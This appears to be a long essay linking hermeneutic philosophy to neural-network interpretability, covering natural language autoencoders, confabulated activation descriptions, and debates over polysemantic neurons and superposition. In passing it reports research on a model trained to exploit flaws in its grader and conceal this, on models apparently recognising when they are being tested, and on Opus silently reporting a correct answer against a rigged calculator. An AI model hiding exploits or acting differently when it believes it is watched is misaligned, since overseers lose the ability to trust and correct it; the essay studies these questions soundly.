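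Ricoeur held that explaining a text more helps us understand it better, whereas Dilthey had separated explanation from understanding. In *Interpretation Theory*, a reader starts with a guess about the whole, tests it by analysing the text's structure, and returns to the whole with a better understanding. The anthropologist Claude Lévi-Strauss had analysed the Oedipus myth by sorting its episodes into four columns, including one for overrated family ties and one for underrated ones. Ricoeur thought this explained the myth without yet interpreting it, because the reader still had to connect the columns to what the myth is about, such as birth and death. So analysis improves understanding when it helps with the question the reader started from.

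For networks, that question is usually about some behaviour. So a reasonable standard is that an account gives a researcher understanding of a behaviour if it is faithful to the network and lets the researcher work out, without running the network, how the behaviour would change in cases the account was not built from.

### How a natural language autoencoder works

Natural language autoencoders are a hard test for any such standard because their output already reads like an explanation. Anthropic's public announcement, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), contrasts them with older tools whose results trained researchers have to interpret, and calls them a method that "does speak for itself".

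Fraser-Taliente and colleagues make two copies of a language model, the target. One copy becomes the verbalizer. Its prompt asks for a description of a vector and contains a placeholder for that vector. A language model first turns each piece of its prompt into a vector, and the researchers replace the placeholder's vector with an activation h, taken from the target at one layer and one position in the text. The verbalizer then writes a description a few short paragraphs long.

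The other copy becomes the reconstructor. The researchers cut it off after the layer that h came from. It reads the description, without the original text, and a final trained step converts its last activation into a guess ĥ. Training aims to make the guess close to the original:

loss = average of ‖h − ĥ‖²

Here ‖h − ĥ‖² is the squared distance between the two vectors. The researchers scale every activation to length 1 first, so the score ignores its original length. They report the result as the fraction of variance explained:

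FVE = 1 − loss / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

where h̄ is the average activation. Always guessing the average gives 0, and perfect reconstruction gives 1. The autoencoders for three Claude models reached 0.6 to 0.8.

The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression, with the description as input and h as the target. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement. It samples descriptions, and training makes those that lead to a smaller error more likely.

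The loss doesn't require the description to be in English or to have anything to do with h. One way Fraser-Taliente and colleagues keep it readable is to give both copies a warm start before the main training. Claude Opus 4.5 reads snippets of text and writes down what a language model must be "thinking about" at the end of each. The verbalizer learns to produce these summaries from the matching activations, and the reconstructor learns the reverse. This alone gives an FVE of about 0.3 to 0.4. In some early runs without a warm start, the descriptions degenerated into garbled text even though the FVE rose.

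During the main training, a penalty called the Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how far the verbalizer's next-word probabilities have moved from what they were after the warm start. The verbalizer therefore gains little from a code that takes it far from its original style. But Opus 4.5 wrote its summaries from the text alone, without access to any activations, so the verbalizer first learned from guesses about what goes on inside a model.

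### What the descriptions led to

Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Claude Opus 4.6 tends to finish the couplet with "rabbit". The verbalizer's description of Opus's activation at the line break, before the second line begins, already mentions a rabbit. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited this description, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They used the reconstructor to turn both versions into activations, then added the scaled difference between them to Opus's activation at the line break. This worked about half the time, with "mouse" and "house" as the most common new endings, though some of the lines were odd. Replacing the activation outright with the one reconstructed from the edited text didn't change the rhyme at all, although it worked in the older Claude Haiku 3.5.

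So something at the line break related to the rabbit influences the rhyme. But the edited description contained the word "mouse", and the added vector may simply have made that word more likely. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge this and describe another experiment that avoids the problem. When Opus is told in the system prompt that even numbers earn a reward and a user asks for an odd number, it usually gives an even one. The researchers changed "rewarded" to "penalised" in the description and steered with the difference, and Opus gave odd numbers much more often. This is better evidence because the edit didn't contain the answer, but it is fragile. Opus's behaviour depended on small details of the prompt, and the experiment did not seem to replicate on the public version of the model.

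The language-switching case is the most convincing. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in another language. In one conversation, the descriptions mentioned Russian well before Opus replied in Russian, and even before the word "vodka" in the user's message. Opus still replied in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". Descriptions of five such conversations, in five languages, showed the same pattern. The researchers suspected that training had taught the model to guess a user's "real" language, and they found training examples in which the prompt had been translated into English but the answer was still in the original language.

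This is close to the sequence Ricoeur described. The researchers began with a puzzling behaviour, made a guess based on the verbalizer's output, analysed it, and could then say what would prevent the behaviour. Most of the explanation came from the training data.

The descriptions also contain inventions, which researchers call confabulations. For a text about Korean historical records, the verbalizer named a chronicle that the text doesn't mention. In *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, Zhang and Turner (2026) report that 64% of the Opus 4.6 autoencoder's claims about a text's theme hold up, but only 28% of those about named entities and 24% of those about details. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise people to look for themes that recur over several positions in the text.

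Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of inventions stayed roughly flat during training. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) repeated the training on three open models and found that unsupported claims and bad writing increased as the FVE rose. The same training also made the descriptions more useful for answering questions about the text.

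### The argument that reconstruction only identifies

Anthropic's announcement counts an explanation as good if it leads to an accurate reconstruction. Šekrst and Geld argue that a reconstruction score can't support this. One can set out their argument in six steps:

1. An explanation of an activation is faithful only if the role it assigns to the activation is the role the activation plays in producing the output.
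2. A description affects the score only through the vector that the reconstructor makes from it.
3. To lead the reconstructor to the right vector, a description only has to identify the activation. It doesn't have to characterise it, that is, say what it does.
4. A false characterisation therefore scores as well as a true one if it leads to a vector equally close to the original.
5. So a good score doesn't establish that a characterisation is true.
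6. Researchers can turn to independent checks, but these are missing for hidden goals and unspoken beliefs, which are what the tool is meant to find.

The first step is a definition, and the second follows from how the autoencoder works. For the third, Šekrst and Geld imagine describing a state as one that responds to words like "sorry" and that the model is using to soften bad news. The reconstructor may need only the part about "sorry". If so, deleting the part about bad news, or replacing it with a claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class, would hardly change the score.

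They admit that characterising words sometimes affect the reconstruction, as "penalised" did, but argue that the score then depends on where the word moves the vector, whether or not what it says is true. A good score would still be some evidence of truth if true claims usually led to closer vectors than false ones. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted single claims from descriptions, deleting true ones damaged the reconstruction more, on average, than deleting false ones. However, the effect was noisy, and all the claims were about the input text. Nobody has shown the same for claims about what the model is doing.

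Other experiments show that descriptions can identify activations reliably and still be inaccurate. In *Cycle-Consistent Activation Oracles*, Chalnev (2026) independently trained a similar pair of models, then had one describe each of 1,000 activations and the other turn each description back into a vector. In 95.7% of cases, the original activation was the nearest of the 1,000 to the reconstructed vector. Yet for a text in which Alice gives apples to Bob, the description might be about Sarah giving away marbles. For sums, the descriptions mostly contained the same few numbers whatever the answer was, although a simple probe could read the first digit of the answer from the activation. Chalnev concludes that the retrieval result mostly confirms that the round trip from activation to description and back works, not that the descriptions are good.

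Chalnev also points out that the easiest way to get a good reconstruction is to guess the original text. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* reports the same problem for activation oracles, which are models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Many of their apparent successes came from paraphrasing the text near the activation. By the definition above, such a paraphrase is a redescription for any researcher who already has the text.

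In *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, Denamganaï (2026) used the autoencoder's reconstructor to score an activation's own description against alternatives. The correct description scored higher than descriptions of other activations in all 320 comparisons, but it scored higher than a copy of itself with one claim made false only 60.2% of the time, where chance is 50%. The 60.2% figure comes from 35 cases and assumes that the verbalizer's original claim was true. These claims are often false, so some of the comparisons may have been between two false claims. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) reversed single claims in descriptions from a publicly released autoencoder and found that the reconstruction detectably depended on only about 2% of the specific claims. Dingeto calls this a lower bound because the test misses many claims that do matter.

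### Four activations and four names

A small example shows why descriptions can all be false even when the score is perfect. Suppose a network moves a dot on a screen and has only four activations. The activation (1, 0) moves the dot right, (0, 1) up, (−1, 0) left and (0, −1) down. The verbalizer calls them "right", "up", "left" and "down", and the reconstructor is a table that converts each name back into its vector. The loss is 0. The average activation is (0, 0), and each activation is at squared distance 1 from it, so the FVE is 1 − 0/1 = 1.

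We can permute the names so that the verbalizer writes "left" for (1, 0), "right" for (−1, 0), "down" for (0, 1) and "up" for (0, −1). If the reconstructor keeps its old table, every guess lands on the opposite point, at squared distance 4, and the FVE falls to 1 − 4/1 = −3. But the reconstructor trains together with the verbalizer. Once it has learned a new table, the loss is 0 and the FVE is 1 again, although every description is false.

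A description can also be true and informative without improving the reconstruction. Suppose the verbalizer writes "horizontal" for both (1, 0) and (−1, 0). This rules out half the possibilities, but the two activations average to (0, 0), so the reconstructor's best guess is no better than it would be with no description. Lek and colleagues use the same four points to make this argument. They instead give the reconstructor a noisy version of the activation and have it use the description to help remove the noise. "Horizontal" is then useful because it rules out the vertical directions. For the open model Gemma-3-12B, the share of claims that the text contradicted or didn't support was 61% with this method, compared with 78% under ordinary training.

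### What the warm start, the penalty and independent checks add

A real verbalizer can't permute its names so easily. After the warm start, both copies already use "left" to mean left, and the penalty discourages departures from that usage. Tests on finished autoencoders suggest that the warm start and penalty mostly work. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased descriptions or translated them into French, and the FVE fell only slightly. Translation into French should have destroyed any private code the two copies relied on.

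However, Dingeto observed this danger in small artificial settings where every fact was known. In all five runs, the reconstructor had come to rely on false wording. Dingeto then used a reconstructor that had not trained with the verbalizer, which amounts to keeping the old table in the example above. The dependence on false wording largely disappeared, but the dependence on true claims remained.

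The warm start and the penalty help the words keep their ordinary meanings, which the sentences need in order to be true or false at all, but they don't make the sentences true. Zhang and Turner tested this on the open model Qwen2.5-7B by asking Claude to write false summaries for the warm start. The resulting autoencoder reached an FVE of 0.68, close to the 0.70 of one with a normal start, but only 0.7% of its claims were true of the text, compared with 7.6% for the normal one. In another run, they added a sentence saying that Carthage must be destroyed to every summary, and the verbalizer dropped it within 100 training steps. Training seems to remove words that don't help reconstruction, but it doesn't reliably correct false words that are useful for it.

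This may be partly because even the false summaries usually quoted the text's last word correctly, and the part of a description about the last word contributes most to the reconstruction. Qwen2.5-7B is also a small, older model. The Opus 4.6 autoencoder's claims are true far more often even though its FVE is lower, at 0.61, which is another reason not to treat FVE as a measure of truth.

Independent checks provide stronger evidence of understanding. In one test, a rigged calculator returned 492 for a problem whose answer was 491, and Opus reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The descriptions suggested that the model had already worked out the answer and relied on that. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues then used attribution graphs, which estimate how much each feature contributed to an output, and found support for the same explanation. Šekrst and Geld accept such results, but in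 the sixth step they object that no similar check is available where it matters most.

Their main example is the belief that a test is under way. According to Anthropic, the descriptions indicate this belief on 26% of the problems in a well-known coding benchmark, but in less than 1% of ordinary conversations. When researchers rewrote test prompts to be more realistic, the measure fell or stayed about the same. Šekrst and Geld reply that a state that responds to artificial prompts or benchmark formatting would behave the same way, and so far they are right. But researchers could separate these readings by putting ordinary requests into benchmark format and tests into the format of everyday messages, then checking whether the state appears with the tests or with the benchmark format. This would be laborious and might not rule out other explanations, so the sixth step is better read as claiming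 that the readings are difficult to separate than that they are impossible to separate.

In one case, researchers knew the hidden goal because they had trained a version of Haiku 3.5 to exploit known flaws in the model that graded its answers and to conceal this. AI agents with an autoencoder discovered the goal in 12% to 15% of attempts, without access to the training data. Agents with other tools discovered it in less than 3%. So descriptions of a model's goals are sometimes true. But the verbalizer had started as a copy of the model under investigation, and it may have drawn on knowledge of the goal in its own weights instead of reading it from the activation.

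### Dallas, Texas, Austin

Šekrst and Geld contrast reconstruction with an experiment that Jack Lindsey and colleagues published in 2025. Lindsey's team asked Haiku 3.5 for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. An attribution graph suggested that a feature for Texas became active before the model answered "Austin". But the model might have reached that answer through a learned association between Dallas and Austin, without using the Texas feature. The researchers therefore suppressed the Texas feature and activated one for California in its place, and the model answered "Sacramento".

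The researchers had not put Sacramento into the model, and could predict it only because, on their account, the model finds the capital of whichever state it currently represents. If the representation of Texas had played no part in the answer, replacing it should have made no difference. The mouse experiment was weaker in this respect, because the edited description contained the new rhyme. The experiment with rewards and penalties was more like the Texas one. An autoencoder's description can therefore lead to the same kind of test, and Šekrst and Geld propose a routine for it. Researchers would edit the part of a description that covers what an internal state does, and mark that part as unverified if the reconstruction stays the same. If the reconstruction changes, they would steer the model with the difference between the two reconstructions and check whether the result is what they would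 expect if the edited claim were true.

The features in the Texas result belong to a replacement model, which researchers trained to imitate Haiku and whose parts are easier to read, so the account may be true only of the imitation. Haiku itself gave the answer "Sacramento", which makes this less likely. Each graph also takes a lot of human work, so the method is hard to apply on a large scale.

By the standard proposed above, someone with this account understands a little of the model. They can predict, without running the model, that a feature for Georgia should produce "Atlanta", but they can't explain how it gets from Dallas to Texas or from a state to its capital.

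## The hermeneutic circle: parts and wholes

Lindsey's team named a feature "Texas" partly because of its place in the model's computation, after the mention of Dallas and before the answer "Austin". They also used that feature to understand how the model got from Dallas to Austin. People who interpret texts likewise use the whole to understand the parts and the parts to understand the whole. Critics of this hermeneutic circle have long worried that it lets a wrong reading support itself.

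### How the circle works

In Shakespeare's *Julius Caesar*, Mark Antony tells the crowd at Caesar's funeral that Brutus is an honourable man. The line sounds polite the first time, but Antony repeats it until the crowd hears an accusation. A listener needs the rest of the speech to hear the irony in the line, and the speech becomes an accusation only through lines like this one.

Mantzavinos thinks the philologist Friedrich Ast was probably the first to draw attention to this circularity. In 1808 Ast wrote that the basic law of all understanding is to find the spirit of the whole through the individual part and to grasp the part through the whole. Schleiermacher adopted the principle in a lecture of 1829.

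Ast and Schleiermacher were describing how someone comes to understand a text. In 1985, the Canadian philosopher Charles Taylor made the stronger claim that the only evidence for a reading is other readings. He argued that someone defending a disputed reading of a whole text can only appeal to readings of particular passages, which depend on readings of other passages and eventually on a reading of the whole.

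This stronger claim fits networks less well. When a researcher raises neuron 2's activation in the toy network and the output changes to "car", people who otherwise disagree can agree on that result. Taylor's problem returns when the researcher has to decide whether two things that activate a neuron are the same kind of thing, because no instrument measures that.

Many philosophers hold that the meaning of a sentence depends only on its words and how they are arranged. Mantzavinos warns against assuming that the meaning of a text likewise depends only on its sentences and their arrangement. Interpretability researchers have often started from the parts. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes the field as an attempt to understand networks by breaking them into components that are easier to understand than the whole. A network's output can be computed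 from its weights and input, but that doesn't mean a person can understand the parts before the whole.

### Four circles under one name

Dagfinn Føllesdal, Lars Walløe and Jon Elster pointed out in 1996 that people use the name for four different circles. All four have counterparts in work on networks:

| Circle | In reading a text | In studying a network |
|---|---|---|
| Whole and part | The speech gives a line its tone, and the lines make up the speech. | A neuron's role depends on its circuit, and the circuit consists of neurons. |
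| Subject and object | A reader brings expectations to the text, and the text changes them. | A researcher expects neurons to match familiar concepts, and odd neurons change that expectation. |
| Hypothesis and evidence | A theory of the text picks out the details that matter, and those details are the test of the theory. | A theory of how networks store features picks out which activations are noise, and the activations are the test of the theory. |
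| Question and answer | An answer shows the reader what to ask next. | Someone who learns what activates a neuron starts to ask what the neuron contributes. |

Distinguishing the four circles helps because they need different remedies. A researcher who can't tell what a neuron does can look at more of its circuit. That may not help a researcher whose hypothesis determines which activations count, because looking further may only reveal more of the activations it selects. The circle of subject and object belongs to the theory of prior frames, the expectations that interpreters start with.

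### The charge that the circle is vicious

The objection is that if the reading of a line depends on the reading of the speech, and vice versa, then neither reading has independent support.

Mantzavinos points out that the hermeneutic circle is not circular in the strict logical sense, because nobody is proving a statement by assuming it or defining a word by using it. Two beliefs can also legitimately support each other. The philosopher Susan Haack compares evidence to a crossword, where each answer has to fit both its clue and the answers that cross it. A solver who ignored the clues could still fill the grid with words that fit one another, and every one could be wrong. So mutual support is worth something only if the beliefs also have some support from outside.

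Heidegger rejected the charge altogether. He thought that people always understand their world in some way before they interpret anything in it, so the circle belongs to the structure of all understanding. He concluded that interpreters should try to enter the circle in the right way rather than look for a way out. The German philosopher Hans Albert objected that Heidegger had made his view immune to criticism by presenting it as something we know prior to any experience.

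Albert's objection is fair if someone uses Heidegger to defend a particular reading. If all understanding is circular, circularity can't be what makes a reading bad, and its critics need another way to show that it is. Heidegger was describing human existence and was not trying to give them a method, but a researcher who wants to know whether a neuron's label is right needs one.

Wolfgang Stegmüller, a philosopher of science, treated the circle as a problem of method. He found six dilemmas under the name and argued that the most important ones arise in every discipline. One of these is the difficulty of distinguishing facts from background knowledge. To test a hypothesis, people have to separate the observations that could count against it from the knowledge they take for granted, but they can't tell which is which from the observations alone.

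Stegmüller's literary example is a song by the medieval poet Walther von der Vogelweide. A man offers a girl a garland, they make love under a tree in blossom, and he wakes up. Editors have disagreed about the order of the stanzas. An editor who assumes that the song describes a dream can arrange the stanzas to fit that reading, and the arrangement then looks like evidence for it.

His other example is the quasar 3C 273. Astronomers could not explain the lines in its spectrum until 1963, when Maarten Schmidt recognised the pattern of hydrogen, shifted towards the red by about 16%. Those who took the expansion of the universe for granted could infer from this shift that the object was very far away and therefore extremely bright. Others could ask whether strong gravity had shifted the light of something much closer.

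Stegmüller concluded that only the researchers can solve the problem, by agreeing through critical discussion on what counts as fact and what counts as background for the hypothesis. This agreement lets them test the hypothesis, but it can be mistaken even if the whole field shares it.

Mantzavinos suggests thinking of the circle as a search. People usually understand sentences without effort, and they notice parts and wholes only when something goes wrong. Someone who reads "The old man the boats" takes "man" for a noun, gets stuck, and goes back to find that "man" is the verb. Psychologists can study how readers do this. On this view, the circle describes how people arrive at a hypothesis, and it is harmless there because a hypothesis can come from anywhere. Føllesdal, Walløe and Elster instead locate all four circles in the justification of an interpretation, where circularity can do harm.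 The recent dispute about neurons involves both how people arrive at hypotheses and how they justify them.

### How one neuron became evidence for superposition

In *Zoom In* (2020), Olah, Cammarata, Schubert and colleagues studied InceptionV1, an image-recognition network that Google researchers built in 2014. They reported mostly encouraging results. They could follow how the network assembled a dog's head from eyes, snout, fur and tongue, or a car from wheels and windows. They also came to understand some neurons that had at first seemed inscrutable.

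One neuron responded to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. The researchers considered whether these had something in common and decided that they did not. They had generated images to activate the neuron as strongly as possible, and saw a cat's eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, but no shared feature.

*Zoom In* also described a circuit in which a car feature seemed to spread into several neurons that mainly detected dogs, an arrangement it called superposition. Since cars and dogs rarely appear in the same place, the network could save neurons by storing the car feature among the dog neurons and recovering it later. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage et al., 2022) then showed that very small networks do overlap features in this way when the features are rare enough.

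The cat and car neuron became the standard illustration of polysemanticity. Scott Alexander's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* (2023) presented it to a wide audience as the puzzle that the work on toy models had solved. AISafety.info, an introductory site on AI safety, used it to explain polysemantic neurons. But as *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* explains, researchers observe polysemanticity, whereas superposition, offered as the solution, is a hypothesis about how networks represent things.

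The superposition hypothesis changed how researchers treated puzzling neurons. If a network combines features in a neuron only because they don't interfere with each other, the combination means almost nothing, and there is little reason to look for a connection. Each neuron that seemed mixed could count as more evidence for superposition. Other results from 2023 seemed to fit the hypothesis. When Bricken and colleagues scored how well people could interpret the neurons of a small language model, the median neuron got 0 out of 14. A project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

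### Cammarata's second reading

In October 2026, Cammarata, who now works at the company Goodfire, concluded that he and his colleagues had misread this evidence. He now thinks the neuron responded to a V shape that cats and cars share. *Media Monitor* (2026) summarises the *MIT Technology Review* article that reported his new reading.

This reading is more informative because it can fail in more ways. If it is right, the neuron should respond to a V that belongs to neither a cat nor a car, and should respond less to a car front whose V has been painted over. The reading "cats and cars, for no particular reason" makes no such predictions. However, the 2020 team looked for a shared feature in their images and saw none, so anyone who proposes one has to explain why those images didn't show it.

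Cammarata's case against the car and dog circuit is stronger. If the network had stored the car feature among the dog neurons, later neurons would have to use the combination to recover it. Cammarata reports that nothing in the network does this, and he knows of no second published circuit of this kind. In 2020 the researchers had looked at how the car feature entered the dog neurons and inferred what happened next. Following the circuit further made it possible to check that inference, so the interpretation of the part was corrected by looking at more of the whole, as the hermeneutic circle describes.

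The last layer of InceptionV1 provides another test. Cammarata and his colleagues originally found almost no interpretable neurons there. He later trained versions of the model with architectural improvements that other researchers had introduced to help deep layers learn. The model's size and training data stayed the same, but he found 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret. If a shortage of neurons had made the original layer hard to interpret, the same layer in the new versions should have been hard to interpret too.

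He also trained versions that differed in size by a factor of 300. Neurons in the smaller versions stood for broader categories, such as one neuron for many kinds of car, which larger networks divided among several neurons. One might have expected the smaller versions to pack unrelated things together more often instead. These comparisons are good evidence against the old explanation of InceptionV1, but they rely on Cammarata's judgement about which neurons are easy to interpret. They also don't show that superposition never happens, and the toy networks of 2022 remain examples of it.

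He explains most of the remaining oddities by what he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron learns during training to detect new patterns that build on those it already detects. One neuron in a language model first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then the phrase "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who looked only at the finished neuron might well call it polysemantic, but these parts make sense within the whole of its training history.

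### What counts as one thing

Cammarata treats a neuron's positive and negative activations separately and calls each side a pole. In preliminary audits of the open language model Qwen3-32B, he and his colleagues estimate that about 90% of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. In smaller samples he examined more closely, about 97% of poles had no arbitrary mixtures when he considered only strong activations.

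He admits that these numbers depend on how far one looks into the weak activations and on what one counts as "one thing". For example, someone has to decide whether closely related idioms in two languages count once or twice. He doesn't think much depends on the exact figure, and says he kept it because early readers felt lost without one. He cares more about why things share a neuron.

In the toy network, the number of jobs neuron 1 has depends on which description we choose. The neuron raises the cat and car scores and lowers the dog score, so it has two jobs if we call it a detector of cats and cars, but only one if we call it a detector of things that aren't dogs. Both descriptions fit every picture of a single object, because the network handles only cats, cars and dogs. They would differ for a picture of a bicycle, since only the second predicts that neuron 1 would respond.

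A comment on *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* makes a related point with a joke about physics. Someone studies a quantity that rises when a system gets warmer, notices that it also rises when two separate gases mix, and concludes that it must be polysemantic. The quantity is entropy, which looks like a mixture of different things only to someone who lacks the concept.

So a researcher who finds no connection may not know enough. It is just as easy to see a connection that isn't there, because people can connect almost any two things. The psychologist Lawrence Barsalou noted that children, jewellery and paintings seem to have little in common until someone mentions what to save from a burning house. Tigges and colleagues, Cammarata's collaborators at Goodfire, describe a neuron for Colorado that also has a rare second use for tornadoes. A reader might connect the two through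 the weather on the plains or through the last three letters. Both explanations sound reasonable, but if the reason is spelling, the neuron might also respond to "desperado", and if it is weather, the neuron might respond to Kansas. Until someone checks such cases, the reader has no evidence for choosing between them.

Cammarata's example of a neuron for the *Titanic* shows both the value and the danger of the circle. An automatic tool reported that the neuron had unrelated jobs. Closer inspection corrected this report by showing that the neuron was often detecting that the word "boat" came next, which the tool had missed because it used only the preceding text. Cammarata adds that a closer look at such "unrelated jobs" almost always ends this way.

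If researchers re-examine only the neurons that seem mixed, their estimate of how many neurons are mixed can only fall. The same imperfect tool must sometimes show one job where a neuron has two, and nobody will notice unless someone also re-examines the neurons that seemed clean. Researchers who believe that networks are clean may also keep looking for a connection between a neuron's apparent jobs until they find one, whereas believers in superposition had too little reason to look.

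### Reading a neuron by what it contributes

One way to depend less on judgements of similarity is to ask what each neuron adds to the model's computation, as Shone and Dunlap (2026) did at Anthropic in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*. For years, researchers had mostly asked what activates a neuron.

A neuron in a language model adds a fixed vector, multiplied by its activation, to a running total that later layers read. Many different things can activate it, but it can push the total only along one line, in either direction. Shone and Dunlap describe a neuron in the open model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that plays a part both when the model names the author of the fourth Gospel and when it names a password-cracking program called John the Ripper. The neuron looks polysemantic when judged by its inputs, but in both cases it adds "John". An automatically written description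 of when the neuron activates doesn't mention John.

This is the circle of question and answer. The researchers' first answer, a list of unrelated inputs, was correct, and it led them to a better question. The new reading is also more precise about what the neuron represents. The evangelist and the program share only a name, so the neuron seems to contribute a word, and a label that mentioned Gospels would be wrong.

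Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This figure describes what a neuron adds at one moment, so it doesn't confirm Cammarata's 90%, which describes a pole's whole range of use. It also still depends on someone's judgment about which concepts are unrelated.

Tests where that decision matters less provide more useful support. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap selected neurons by what activates them and what they contribute, and used them to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than a keyword search, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They also changed a model's behaviour about as well as trained steering methods, and helped an auditor find hidden behaviours. The neurons would probably have been less useful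 if the readings had been mere stories.

Tigges and colleagues also moved from what activates a neuron to its role in circuits. They said it would have counted against them if single neurons had no identifiable role, if their strongest activations were too varied for any short description, or if the descriptions were too vague to predict activations. In the model they studied, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, most neurons had a single role or one that clearly mattered most, and machine-written descriptions predicted activations well. They accept that some neurons are polysemantic.

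### From neurons to the whole network

These roles concern a neuron's strong activations. Most activations are weak, and researchers have to decide whether to treat them as facts about the neuron or as background. This is Stegmüller's dilemma. Tigges and colleagues addressed it by setting the weakest 92.2% of the activations to zero each time the model processed a text. The model's loss, a measure of how bad its predictions are, rose by only 2.9%.

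That is a good reason to concentrate on strong activations when explaining the model's ordinary behaviour, but a weaker one when the behaviour is rare, because loss is an average. If one picture in a thousand showed a cat next to a dog, the toy network's mistake on those pictures would hardly affect its average loss.

The result also comes from a single model with an unusual structure. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B is a mixture-of-experts model, which contains many small subnetworks called experts. A router sends each token (a word or piece of a word) to a few of them. One further expert is always active, and Tigges and colleagues left it untouched. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) counted that expert too and found that the same rule keeps about 18% of the active neurons, compared with 7.8% in the original measurement. Ranking all the neurons together can reduce this to 12% for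 the same loss.

inneratom-ai then tested 23 open models with between 270 million and 35 billion parameters. In each, they measured how many neurons the model has to keep on each token if its loss may rise by no more than 2.9%. In all four families of ordinary, or dense, models, the larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number of them:

| Family | Model sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
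|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

In Gemma 3, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the total number of neurons grew 36-fold, so the number needed rose about 20-fold. Whether large models are "cleaner" therefore depends on whether one counts the share or the number. The number matters more to a person who wants to follow how a model chose its next word, and 286,000 neurons are far too many to read one by one, even if every one has a perfect label.

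inneratom-ai also found that a neuron can look clean because of something outside it. In mixture-of-experts models, the strongest activations of an expert's neurons fall on only a few distinct tokens, but this is true only among the tokens that the router sends to that expert. In two such models, inneratom-ai sorted the same tokens with a standard clustering method in place of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective. Much of their apparent cleanness thus came from the sorting. They have not yet made this check on the model that Goodfire used, where the router's choice depends much less on which token it receives, so the result may be different there.

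Critics of Cammarata's essay mostly objected to the conclusions people were drawing about whole networks. According to *Media Monitor*'s summary of the *MIT Technology Review* article, Chris Potts of Stanford University said that the essay is little more than a hunch and doesn't make the underlying problems easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center objected that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture, since by his estimate more than 99.99% of what happens inside the best models is still not understood. Neel Nanda found the work interesting but didn't think it significantly changed the overall state of interpretability. Cammarata said that some people had taken his claims too far and that it is still an open question how much combinations of neurons matter.

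Potts's word "hunch" fits the 90% estimate, but it is too harsh for the work on InceptionV1, where Cammarata changed the architecture and compared the results. Hilton's figure is compatible with Cammarata's because they measure different things. Someone can look up every word of a contract in a foreign language and still not know who owes what to whom. Shone and Dunlap's work on facts shows that understanding the parts of a network can likewise leave the whole unexplained. To make a model get a fact wrong, they usually had to change many neurons. Most of these represented concepts related to the fact and could be read individually, but a researcher would still have to work out how they combine to produce the answer.

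inneratom-ai plan to test the 90% estimate next, by labelling neurons. Their raters will also have to decide whether Colorado and tornadoes are one thing or two. The answer would be worth more if the raters first had to say whether the neuron will respond to "desperado".

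## What the interpreter brings: the prior frame

A prior frame is the set of concepts, expectations and questions that an interpreter has before starting. Heidegger and Gadamer argued that nobody can interpret anything without one. Two raters can look at the same list of activations and disagree about whether a neuron responds to one concept or two, because they have different prior ideas of what belongs together. Researchers who study networks have sometimes changed their frame and found structure they had missed, but at other times what they thought they had found came from the frame rather than the network.

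### Heidegger's fore-structure

In *Being and Time*, Heidegger divides what an interpreter brings into three parts. *The Historical Situation of Thought as a Hermeneutic Principle*, an essay on Gadamer's use of the idea, describes them as ways in which people anticipate and prepare for what they will discover. Suppose someone finds a letter in a dead relative's desk:

- Fore-having (*Vorhabe*) is familiarity with the setting in which the thing already has a place. The finder knows what letters are for and roughly who was who in the family.
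- Fore-sight (*Vorsicht*) is the point of view from which the interpreter looks at the thing. Someone who wants to know who owed money to whom will skip the remarks about the weather.
- Fore-conception (*Vorgriff*) is the stock of concepts that the interpreter has ready. If the finder thinks only of loans and gifts, a payment in the letter will have to be one or the other, even if the family had an arrangement that was neither.

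Each part has a counterpart in the study of networks, and each can go wrong separately. A researcher starts with certain texts or pictures to run through the network, an aspect of its neurons to examine, and a vocabulary for describing the results. For example, the neuron that contributes "John" in Shone and Dunlap's work looked like a jumble as long as researchers asked only what activates it, because their fore-sight was inadequate even though their concepts were good enough.

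Heidegger thought some fore-structures were better than others. He wrote that interpreters must keep working out their fore-structure from the things themselves rather than accept it from passing fancies or popular opinion. But he gave no procedure for doing so.

### Gadamer's defence of prejudice

Gadamer took over the fore-structure and called its contents prejudices. The German word, *Vorurteil*, means a judgement made beforehand. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hans-Georg Gadamer (1900—2002)* explains that Gadamer uses the word neutrally because nobody knows in advance which prejudices deserve to be kept. He accused the Enlightenment of a "prejudice against prejudice". Descartes could not discard every belief that wasn't clear and distinct, as he had hoped to, because he needed a language to state his doubts in and could not have learned one without acquiring many beliefs.

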